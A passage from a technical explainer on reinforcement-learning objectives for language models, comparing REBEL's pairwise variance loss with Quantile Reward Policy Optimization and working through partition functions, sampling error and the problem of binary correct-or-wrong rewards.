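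A variance is also half the average squared difference between two independent draws. REBEL's loss on pairs, which fits differences in log-ratio to differences in reward, is therefore the same objective, computed on two responses at a time. Averaging over pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for any group of two or more responses. The objective does not take the logarithm of a sample average, so a small $N$ does not bias it.

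Hard prompts are still a problem for the variance loss, but the failure is milder. When all eight responses are wrong, regression on the log-mean-exp trains the policy to keep each wrong answer at its original probability. The variance loss only requires the eight log-ratios to be equal, so it does not determine how much total probability wrong answers should have. Once the data include one correct response, such as a demonstration, the loss trains the policy toward the right difference of $1/\beta$ nats between the log-ratios of correct and wrong answers. CBPO cannot make this adjustment because its values are frozen.

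These losses need at least two responses to the same prompt, and each comparison contains the noise of both. They also share the problem that targets become very large when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.001$, a correct and a wrong answer should differ by 1,000 nats, regardless of how the loss handles $Z$.

### Quantile rewards

Changing the reward can make $Z$ known in advance. In Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its rank among reference responses:

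$$R(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big).$$

A response that scores higher than 90% of the reference policy's responses gets 0.9. If no two responses tie, $R$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, whatever the original rewards looked like. The partition function is then the same for every prompt:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right).$$

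At $\beta = 0.1$ this gives an optimal value of 0.770, with no sampling error.

The ranks still have to come from reference samples. The fraction of $n$ reference responses that score no higher than $y$ is an unbiased estimate of $R$, with a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 0.18 for eight samples. The error enters the target linearly, so the downward bias of the logarithm disappears. However, dividing by $\beta = 0.1$ raises that bound to 1.8 nats. Eight samples also cannot distinguish between two responses that both score higher than all of them.

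The transformation also changes the goal. With Gaussian rewards, responses one and three standard deviations above the mean have ranks of 0.84 and 0.999, so a gap of two standard deviations shrinks to about 0.16. The optimal policy for quantile rewards at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1.3 nats from the reference policy, compared with 50 nats for the original rewards with $\sigma = 1$. Much of the gain in reliability comes from solving an easier problem. Compressing the highest rewards may be an advantage with a learned reward model, whose most extreme scores are the least trustworthy.

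Right-or-wrong rewards break the assumption of no ties. Under the definition above, every correct answer has rank 1 and every wrong one has rank $1-p$, which gives

$$Z = (1-p)\,e^{(1-p)/\beta} + p\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

This depends on $p$, which is still unknown after eight wrong answers. Breaking ties at random would restore the uniform distribution, but it would give different rewards to equally correct answers, and the rank of a response would still depend on $p$. Quantile rewards therefore suit learned reward models with continuous scores much better than answer checkers.
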